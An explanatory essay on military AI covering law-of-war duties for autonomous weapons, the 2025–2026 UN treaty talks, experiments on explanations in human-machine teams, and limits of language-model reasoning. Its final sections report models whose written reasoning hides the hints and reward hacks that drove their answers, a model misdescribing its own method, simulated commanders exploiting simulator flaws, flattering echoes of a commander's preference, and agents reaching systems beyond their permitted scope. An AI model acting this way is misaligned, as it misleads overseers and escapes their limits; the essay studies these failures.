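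But a record of success is useful only while the machine and the conditions stay similar. The same letter describes the goal as "a system built to adapt at scale", with commanders in the Pacific and Europe expected to choose different mixes of equipment. A drone's good record over Polish farmland is weak evidence of how it will perform over the Philippine Sea. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when an approved weapon's algorithms, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers considered. If engineers retrain a drone's software every few weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, somebody has to decide each time whether it is still the weapon that the reviewers approved and the operators trained on.

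## What do the law of war and the treaty talks require?

A government can rewrite policies such as Directive 3000.09 and JSP 936 on its own authority, but not the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. That law's main rules on attacks predate learned software and contain no general duty to understand a machine. But they do require commanders to foresee certain things, which may be impossible without some understanding of how the machine works.

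### Duties that depend on foresight

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, sets out these duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC's starting point is that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target and probably won't know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. After activation, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of tank.

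The ICRC argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because no person can make the legal assessments after that. (Not everyone agrees about when an attack begins.) At activation, the commander must ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians, civilian property, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Enemy tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, so they will almost certainly still be lawful targets in an hour. A bridge is a military objective only in some circumstances, such as when enemy forces are about to cross it. If they turn back, it may be a civilian object again before the weapon arrives. People's status can change within seconds, and a soldier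 laying down a rifle to surrender may look the same in sensor data as one preparing to fire.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the commander anticipates. The commander therefore has to forecast both and compare them. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts its power.

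*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify targets, minimise civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander must take them however fast the weapon is, and may have to use a slower weapon if that would let a person step in and prevent harm.

Reviewing new weapons requires foresight much earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC concludes that the reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon, and that states must repeat the review if new software affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. Frequent retraining could therefore require frequent legal reviews.

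### A strike by an unknown route

Suppose an enemy radar covers a valley that a division has to enter tomorrow. The enemy moves the radar between three known sites. An autonomous drone can find and destroy it tonight, but nobody can predict the drone's route, which depends on wind, jamming and where the radar turns out to be. The staff makes these estimates:

| Site | Chance that the radar is there | Expected civilian deaths from a strike |
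| --- | --- | --- |
| Open hillside | 70% | 0 |
| Near a farm | 20% | 2 |
| Beside a block of flats | 10% | 20 |

The commander reasonably judges that opening the valley could justify five civilian deaths but not 20. (There are no such numbers in the law, and another reasonable commander might choose different ones.) The average for the mission is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.4 deaths, which is within the limit. But on the ICRC's reading every possible strike has to be lawful, and a strike beside the flats would not be, so the commander has to put that site off limits and accept a 10% chance that the drone will come back without finding the radar.

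After that, the worst expected result is two deaths, and the attack is proportionate whichever site the drone strikes. The route matters only if it changes who might be harmed. If the enemy could shoot the drone down over a town, for example, the commander must include the people below in the expected harm or forbid the drone to fly there. No rule requires the commander to predict the rest of the route. The commander must still ask whether another feasible weapon would endanger fewer civilians.

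This answer depends on whether the table is complete. If the drone mistakes a lorry with a mast for a radar once in 20 flights, the table needs a fourth row. If it does so once in ten million flights, the mistake is more like the rare malfunctions that can affect any weapon. The law's only threshold between these cases is whether the mistake is reasonably foreseeable. Nobody can know which case applies unless someone has tested the drone or understands its sensors well.

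### When the target itself is the surprise

The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems, but a commander who acts on such a system's advice has the same duties in any attack that follows. Those duties are lighter for much of a campaign plan, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and a march like Grant's is not itself an attack. A commander may lawfully order such a march without understanding why it should work, but must take constant care to spare civilians along the way.

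The law is much stricter about a plan that is novel because of what it would destroy. Suppose a planning system recommends bombing a commercial cold store 40 kilometres behind the front, and gives a high probability that this will stall the enemy's offensive. Nobody at headquarters can see why it would. If the enemy keeps missile batteries there, the building may be a lawful target. If it holds blood for field hospitals, bombing it might stall the offensive just as well but would be unlawful, because the law protects medical stores.

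A building like this is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A commander who knows only that the program predicts success can't establish either point. The commander needs a reason for the target, but it can come from an intelligence officer who finds out about the batteries rather than from the program. The law therefore leaves more room for novel routes and manoeuvres than for novel targets.

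### The Red Cross test

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ban would cover both design and use. It would prohibit some weapons everywhere because nobody could ever anticipate what they would do. It might allow others on the open sea but not in a town, where more things could trigger a strike.

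The ICRC regards this as largely existing law. It likens using a weapon without being able to anticipate its effects to "blind firing", which the law already forbids. Users must understand how the sensors work, what matches the target profile and what effects to expect where they will use the weapon. They must also know how it could fail and how it would react to deception or tampering. The ICRC compares this with what users of a guided bomb need to know, such as whether it relies on a laser, which smoke can block, or on satellite signals, which an enemy can fake.

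This standard is demanding, but it doesn't obviously require users to trace every calculation. The recommended ban concerns a weapon's *effects*, but elsewhere the ICRC writes of its "functioning and effects" or its "output". A drone with an opaque image classifier could pass a test about effects if users knew what it would strike and when it would fail. It probably wouldn't pass if they had to explain each output. The ICRC doesn't say how much understanding is enough.

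It is especially doubtful about weapons that keep learning after activation and about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. The objection must rest on more than probability, since gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land. But they have measured how widely their shells scatter and they choose the point they aim at, whereas a swarm may behave in ways that depend on conditions nobody has measured.

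The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, in places without civilians, under human supervision and within limits on duration, area and number of strikes. These restrictions would go well beyond the proportionality rule. They would bar the drone from attacking the radar near the farm, even though the commander reasonably considers that strike proportionate.

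### Effects or intelligibility

Russia rejects new restrictions on weapons with AI and sees no convincing argument for them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. It holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and wants each state to decide how to exercise human control.

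A more precise argument against the Red Cross test is that the existing rules concern effects. They forbid weapons whose effects an attacker can't limit and attacks expected to cause excessive harm, but they contain nothing about whether anyone understands the weapon. Anti-personnel mines are easy to understand, but most states have banned them because they explode under soldiers and children alike.

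An opaque weapon can be the more humane choice. Suppose a simple seeker hits the wrong vehicle in four out of 100 realistic trials, and an opaque one does so in one out of 100. If both are available, the duty to minimise civilian harm may require the commander to use the opaque seeker, even though a ban on weapons that people can't explain might forbid it.

This is a good argument against requiring an explanation for every choice a machine makes, but a weaker one for letting users remain ignorant of how the machine works. If fog caused the opaque seeker's one error and tonight is foggy, the commander can learn very little from the 1% error rate. Under a rule about effects, users therefore still need some understanding of the machine, because they have to know when their evidence about its effects applies.

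The claim that existing law is enough also assumes that states agree on what it requires. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that states disagree about whether current legal frameworks are enough. The ICRC wants a treaty partly because states interpret the same rules as setting different limits.

### The expert group's text

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, is closer to the effects view than to the Red Cross test. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and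 limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

| Subject | Red Cross position | Expert group's draft, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Ban weapons if users can't sufficiently predict their effects | Ban use if users can't anticipate and limit the effects |
| Reliability | Critical in judging whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature | No standard; states should test weapons, including in realistic simulations |
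| Explainability | Ban weapons if users can't sufficiently explain their effects | No duty to explain; states should provide understandable interfaces and training |
| Changes after activation | Weapons that learn during an attack are probably unlawful | States should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a person |

The draft does not use the words "predict", "reliable" or "explain". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports that some participants in a January 2026 consultation objected that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The change from "predict" to "anticipate" makes little practical difference. It matters more that the draft contains no duty to explain and that it uses "should" rather than "must" for most of the practical measures it sets out for states.

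The rule on mission parameters would limit machines that revise their own goals. An armed underwater vehicle that switched from hunting submarines to attacking surface ships would clearly break it. Hiding from a patrol craft is a harder case, but Turkey's reading of the final text would allow it. A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records Turkey's understanding that a paragraph of the text allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters a human has already authorised.

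The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that its references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing law. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

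### The November 2026 conference

By August, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do next. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

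About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)). Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Under the draft shown at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the negotiations and the prohibitions and restrictions, and its delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes that the United States also weakened the text during the week, but he doesn't report its reasons.

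The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and some observers want states to start a separate process in which no country has a veto.

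The Red Cross test could still enter the new instrument, since the mandate doesn't exclude prohibitions. But Russia opposes new restrictions and can veto it in the talks. Until the talks produce new rules, commanders have to work with the existing ones as their own governments interpret them.

### Who answers for harm that nobody foresaw

Suppose the enemy transmits false satellite signals, and the drone searching for the radar strays out of its area and destroys a bus. Under the group's December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. That rule doesn't determine which person, if any, is to blame.

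If the manual warned about false signals and the commander had received reports of them that morning, sending the drone without a safeguard would probably breach the duty to take precautions. If the commander had no idea what besides a radar could trigger a strike, the ICRC would consider the activation itself an indiscriminate attack. Commanders therefore can't protect themselves by staying ignorant. But if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, the deaths may not be unlawful, because the rules concern expected harm and feasible precautions.

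The state is the easiest party to hold responsible for a breach. Additional Protocol I makes it answerable for the acts of members of its armed forces, and the state may owe compensation even if no individual has committed a crime.

Convicting a person is harder because, under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows when launching it that it will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who carelessly failed to foresee that the attack would destroy the bus would usually lack that knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop crimes that they should have known their forces were committing, but a drone can't commit a crime.

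Opaque systems can also hinder investigations of alleged violations, as Persi Paoli and colleagues warn. The expert group's December draft requires states to have effective ways of investigating incidents, but it doesn't require weapons to record what their sensors detected or which target profile the detected object matched. With such a record, investigators could tell whether false signals had misled the drone or it had mistaken a bus for a radar. In the first case, they would ask what the commander knew about the enemy's jamming, and in the second, whether testing had included buses.

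## Do explanations help operators use a machine that knows more than they do?

Operators need help while they can still stop a strike, not just a record of what the drone detected for investigators to use afterwards. Many researchers have proposed that the machine should explain its choices to operators. Experiments can test whether explanations help by giving people a machine's advice, with or without its reasons, and counting how often they follow it. A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept good advice and to reject bad advice. An explanation that merely makes advice more persuasive leads people to accept more of both, without improving their judgment.

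### Operators of several unmanned vehicles

The US Army's research uses a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), her team describes three levels of information that a machine can give its operator:

1. *What it is doing*: its current state, goals and plan.
2. *Why*: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
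3. *What it expects*: the likely outcome, the chance of success and how uncertain these forecasts are.

A robot carrying supplies for a squad might show that it is turning left, that a wall blocks the direct route, and that the detour will use a moderate amount of battery. Only the second of these levels is an explanation in the strict sense. The first helps people predict what the robot will do, and the third helps them predict the results.

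Joseph Mercado and colleagues ran the best-known test of the model, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, the software recommended a plan and offered a backup. Each student completed eight missions on each of three displays. The first display showed only the plans, the second added reasons such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, and the third added what the software was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect speed. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or a new intelligence report, made the recommended plan wrong.

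Bhaskara (2017), an Australian defence scientist, gives the students' success rates in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The figures for the first display follow from the gains she reports, and the last two columns follow from the other columns, given that five of every eight recommendations were good.

| Display | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice | Right decisions overall | Share of accepted plans that were good |
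| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 74% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 81% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 89% |

A student who always followed the software's advice would have been right 62.5% of the time. Adding reasons helped students about equally whether the advice was good or bad, while adding notes on uncertainty helped almost only when the advice was bad. Neither slowed the students or increased their workload.

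The last column matters for the argument from rivalry. If a broken plan did three times as much harm as a good one did good, more than 75% of accepted plans had to be good for the software to be useful. Students who saw only the plans fell just short of that threshold, while students with the fullest display passed it easily. The software went from slightly harmful to clearly useful with the same error rate, because students with the fullest display were better at telling good plans from broken ones.

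But the software in this trial did not know more than its operators. It was wrong when it failed to account for information the students had, so they could find the omission by comparing its reasons with their own messages. A staff could catch a forgotten fuel convoy the same way. Grant's march was the opposite case, because the planner saw something the doubter had missed. No trial in this series tested that. The students' task was also easier because the supporting information on the display was always accurate and anyone who rejected one plan had another available.

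Later trials were less consistent. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed display, people again did best with the most information, but they took longer to decide. Selkowitz and colleagues tested a simulated supply robot and found that people understood its reasons better when the display also showed the robot's predictions. The effect was modest, as the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot and about 10% in how much they trusted it.

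Adding detail to a good explanation can make it less useful to operators. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town while software suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw the reason for each suggestion, such as "Dense Fog", and accepted fewer bad ones. A third group saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour, and did about as badly as the group that saw no reasons.

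The age of a fog report is accurate and relevant information, but people may not have known how to use it, since fog can lift in an hour or thicken. In the second experiment, where people also had information about the alternative route, the software's reasons made little difference on average, and people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse when given the reasons.

Trust in a machine also depends on more than the reasons it gives. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that more information raised people's trust in a robot only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, concludes from the whole series that transparency improves performance without adding to workload. She also cites an Australian trial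 in which a machine's predictions may have led people to trust it too much when it was unreliable. Planning software raises a similar concern because it typically presents a plan with a high estimated probability of success, and staff who cannot check that estimate may be persuaded by it.

### When the machine is as good as the person, or better

In August 2016, DARPA announced a research programme on explainable AI. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without much loss of accuracy, and explanations that would help users decide when to trust the models. In 2021, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Preference is weak evidence of usefulness, since people may prefer an adviser who sounds confident. The programme's teams found that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and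 that the effort of reading explanations could cancel the benefit. Some teams found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong.

Others found the opposite. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) first reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. In every one, people did better with AI help than alone, but the AI alone did better still.

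| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting someone's income group (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of a meal (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

These people gained between two-thirds and nearly all of the machine's advantage, and lost the rest by overruling it when it was right. Always accepting its answer would have given the best average accuracy, but armed forces have reason to hesitate to adopt that policy, because some errors do far more harm than others. A planning staff that overrules ten sound plans and stops one that would have left an army without fuel scores poorly on accuracy, but it may have saved the campaign.

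Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either did alone, using questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged book reviews or beer reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer to a logic question. The teams did better than people or AI alone in every condition, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

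A hypothetical example shows how these effects cancel out. Suppose half of a machine's recommendations are right, and without explanations people accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They then decide correctly 70% of the time. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, to 90% and 50%, people still decide correctly 70% of the time, but more of their mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations.

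The students in Mercado's study did better, probably because they had different information from the software. A student who read that the software had weighed speed and coverage could see that it had not accounted for the commander's latest message. A reader of a beer review has the same text as the AI, and the highlighted words mostly point to evidence for the AI's answer. In one review that began with praise and ended with complaints, highlighting only the praise could lead people to stop reading too early.

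In a pilot study with 50 people in each condition, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer, and people relied less on wrong advice. For a planning staff, the equivalent is software that presents the case for the second-ranked plan as well as the top-ranked one. This precaution is sensible but unproven, because a similar method, which explained the alternative only when the AI had low confidence, did not significantly improve results in the main study.

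Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) statistically summarizes 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to do better than either partner when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Compared with the better partner alone, combinations also did worse on tasks that required a decision than on tasks that required creating something, such as a text.

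This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a weaker judge in charge of a stronger one without losing performance. Campaign planning may suit a human-machine combination better than the average suggests, since a staff creates much of a plan before anyone decides on it. But none of these experiments used anything like a campaign plan, and in nearly all of them a researcher could look up the right answer afterwards.

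### Trusting a machine with known rules

Operators can misjudge a machine even when engineers wrote every rule in it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight matched the rules for one. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

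On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and noted that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

The Patriot classified targets by rules that people could understand. A short, accurate explanation of its choice would have been that the object was fast and descending towards the crew like an anti-radiation missile. That explanation would probably have made the crew more certain of the wrong answer. They needed to know that a returning friendly aircraft could fit the same rules, and that a missing friendly signal might mean only a broken transmitter. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats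 specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. When a crew has one minute, knowing how a system fails is more useful than knowing why it made a particular choice, and the crew has to learn about those failures before the shift begins.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied who trusts AI advice too readily. In their experiment, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

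If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make some of them worse at using it by turning their suspicion into misplaced confidence. Horowitz and Kahn's study can't establish this, because they compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Culture may matter too. In research that Chen summarises, participants in Taiwan were more willing than those in the United States or Turkey to accept recommendations from a machine that gave no reasons. If an alliance buys one planning system for all its members, their staffs may use it quite differently.

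### The time it takes to ask

People who distrust a machine may lose time. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment described in 2024, leaders lost time questioning the AI's logic. Hill and Blair treat the delay as a drawback of refusing to act on opaque advice, and in a crisis it can be. A recommendation that the cabinet doesn't understand until midnight is useless if an enemy fleet will reach its positions by evening.

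A simulated crisis can show how a delay arises, but not whether the delay was a mistake, which depends on how often the AI was wrong and how often the questions exposed its errors. In Mercado's trial, the fullest display prevented 18 wrong decisions in every 100 without adding time. Preparation may explain the difference. The students had a display that always put the same kind of information in the same place, whereas leaders who start questioning an unfamiliar system during a crisis have to work out what to ask.

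A staff could do much of its questioning beforehand. In exercises, it can learn that its software gives heavy weight to road capacity and little to weather. During an operation, the staff then needs to ask only whether the weather is unusual. This shortens the argument over an ordinary plan but helps less with a strange one, because the staff needs to know why the software departed from how it usually weighs these factors.

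### What Go players had that staffs lack

The best evidence that people can learn to understand a superior machine comes from games, where they had years to do it. In Schut's study, grandmasters nearly doubled their score on AlphaZero's concepts by studying its solutions without any explanation. Professional Go players have done something similar on a much larger scale.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose significantly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves never before recorded in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. So the professionals did more than memorise a few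 machine openings. The study can't rule out other causes, but the timing makes AI by far the most likely cause.

Go professionals learned partly by watching AlphaGo win, and from late 2017 players could also run comparable programs on their own computers. A professional who disagreed with a recommended move could play her own move instead, see how the program responded, and watch her position collapse. The program gave no reasons in words, but it showed her what would go wrong with her own move, which is what a sceptical expert most wants to know.

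This worked because the program's replies were legal moves under the real rules, and because players could confirm the lesson by winning more games. If they misunderstood an idea, they lost and tried again the next day. A military staff can test its plan against an artificial enemy in a simulation, but the plan may lose only because the simulation wrongly lets tanks cross a marsh. The staff also cannot fight the same campaign 50 times to find out whether it has learned the right lesson.

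Even so, a staff could borrow part of the method. Planning software could answer "Why not our plan?" by showing the sequence of enemy moves that defeats it. Officers can often judge well whether an enemy could make those moves. If the sequence is plausible, they have found a weakness in their own plan and have a reason to reconsider the machine's strange plan. If it depends on an impossible move, such as tanks crossing the marsh, they have found an error in the simulation. They would still not know that the machine's plan was good, since an enemy might defeat that one too.

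Air combat is much closer to the conditions in Go, because pilots can fly the same short engagement repeatedly. A squadron that practises against an AI opponent for two years might well learn its tactics, as Go professionals did.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

In a 2024 article, Wood is more sceptical, giving several reasons why explanations, though useful to engineers, may do little for soldiers in combat.

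He considers explanations useless during the mission of an autonomous weapon without human supervision, because nobody is there to read them. They don't help much before launch either, because the weapon's choices will depend on details nobody can know in advance, such as the air temperature and the angle at which it approaches an object. A complete list of everything that might influence it would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit the detail that turns out to matter.

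Wood sees a similar difficulty when a person does supervise the weapon. A brief explanation may leave out the cause of an error, while a full one takes more time and technical knowledge than a soldier has. A soldier who has seen a system perform well may also treat its explanations as justifications and stop looking for flaws. Commanders may assume that anyone can operate a system that explains itself, or that training on one model is enough for another. The military can then end up treating explainability as a formality and fielding a weapon that nobody knows well.

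Wood would rather rely on familiarity, which he illustrates with his dog, Buddy. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including one that means Buddy has smelled food and is trying to reach it before anyone stops him. Wood could describe these differences to a stranger, but the description wouldn't much help someone who had never watched the dog. An animal psychologist who understands why dogs act as they do may predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood can. Wood therefore wants soldiers to be dedicated handlers of particular systems, not just users.

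Wood's military example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units, and he doubts that explainable software would have changed anything. The ship's recordings support him, because they showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew had information at the first of the Army's three levels but misread it under stress.

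Wood is persuasive about short engagements, and the Patriot shootdowns fit his argument well. It is harder to extend to a planning staff. A staff with two days can read a long explanation and ask an engineer about the parts it doesn't follow, so the dilemma between too little and too much is less severe. The vehicle trials also count against a sweeping version of his view, since short statements of reasons and uncertainty did help people reject bad advice. (Those people were students at a desk, and nobody was shooting at them.)

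Familiarity with a machine is less helpful for judging novel solutions. An owner learns what his dog's sniffing means because the dog sniffs every day. A staff that has worked with the same software for two years will likewise know its habits and may sense when something is wrong. But a novel solution is by definition outside those habits, so the staff's experience will warn them about a brilliant plan as well as a broken one. Familiarity can also teach the wrong lesson, as it did for the Patriot's operators, who trusted their system as they had trained to do.

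Wood himself allows for differences between tasks. He is not troubled by opaque software in a dogfight, because fighter aircraft rarely meet civilians and there are few ways to attack the wrong thing. A force could accept strange manoeuvres from such software if it had a good record, and demand explanations only for the rare, slow, high-stakes decisions that Wood's argument covers least well.

### Reasons that a language model writes down

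Planning tools increasingly run on large language models, which can produce a page of reasons for any recommendation in seconds. Many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which a staff officer could easily read as a transcript of the model's thinking. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Its researchers asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switched to C, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the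 models gave different reasons for the answer.

The same team also trained models on questions where choosing a planted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the trick in less than 2% of their written reasoning. This is specification gaming, but the models gave plausible reasons for their answers, so an operator who looked for it by reading those reasons would almost never have found it.

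Even a harmless explanation can be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Another Anthropic team traced the calculations inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which gives the right answer but wasn't the method it had used.

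Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that a model has little opportunity to hide its reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took real work to use, and when the model used them, its written reasoning almost always showed it. A model has to write out a long calculation somewhere, but it can be swayed by a professor's opinion without doing so.

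Both kinds of influence shape a campaign plan. The software may need to write out its estimates of fuel, distances and timings, and the staff can learn a lot from them. But its choice between two plans might depend on something as minor as the professor's remark. If the order at the top of the file mentions that the commander favours a northern route, a language model may recommend that route and list five military reasons for it, giving the commander his own opinion back as independent advice. The staff can test for this by running the request again without the commander's preference, or with the opposite one, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

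All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the ones that armed forces buy today, but the problem they exposed is more general. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations make wrong answers more convincing, and a language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Officers can protect themselves to some extent by treating each reason as a claim about the war that they can check, rather than as an account of how the machine reached its answer. If the software explains a reckless-looking march by stating that the countryside can feed the army, the staff can count the farms, whether or not the farms had anything to do with the recommendation.

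## What can operators rely on when they cannot follow the reasoning?

When a plan comes with reasons, the staff can check them. If the software gives none, or thousands of tiny ones, the staff still has to decide whether a strange plan is a discovery or an error. A program that learns by trial and error can produce either, because it keeps whatever raises its score, which may be a tactic nobody had thought of or a way of exploiting a mistake in the scoring.

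### Tanks across the wadi

A US Army Research Laboratory project shows the difficulty. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes programs that learned to command a simulated brigade attack called TigerClaw. The attackers had to cross a wadi, a desert watercourse passable to vehicles at only a few points. The researchers built the scenario in both an adapted version of StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim. In the StarCraft version, the program earned ten points for crossing the wadi and ten for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost ten for retreating across the wadi or for losing a unit of its own.

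In early experiments, a program exploited a flaw in the simulator that let armoured vehicles drive over impassable ground. The manoeuvre scored well, but real vehicles would have got stuck. Goecks and colleagues warn that people often miss such exploits during training and find them only when they carefully examine what the trained program does.

Another program, trained in OpSim, learned to fight with only its tanks and fighting infantry and to keep its vulnerable units out of contact. Over 100 test battles, it lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4, while a program following rules written by military experts lost about four and destroyed 5.4. An officer can understand the purpose of these tactics, and they may well be good. But the evidence for them is a high score in the simulator where the program trained, and a program can also score highly in a simulator by driving tanks over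 ground that real tanks could not cross.

Specification gaming can come from a badly stated objective, like the order that led a system to destroy the only bridge. It can also come from a gap in the simulator where the program learns, as with the tanks. A commander can correct the order, but engineers have to correct the simulator. The danger extends beyond simulations. In July 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems that their operators had not meant them to touch.

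Running a plan in a simulator that a different team built can help operators tell an exploit from a discovery. A plan that depends on a programming mistake will probably fail there, though a good plan might fail too if the other simulator leaves out a real feature of the ground that the plan uses. Watching the plan unfold also helps. Anyone who knew the terrain could have seen that the tanks were in the wrong place, without knowing anything about neural networks.

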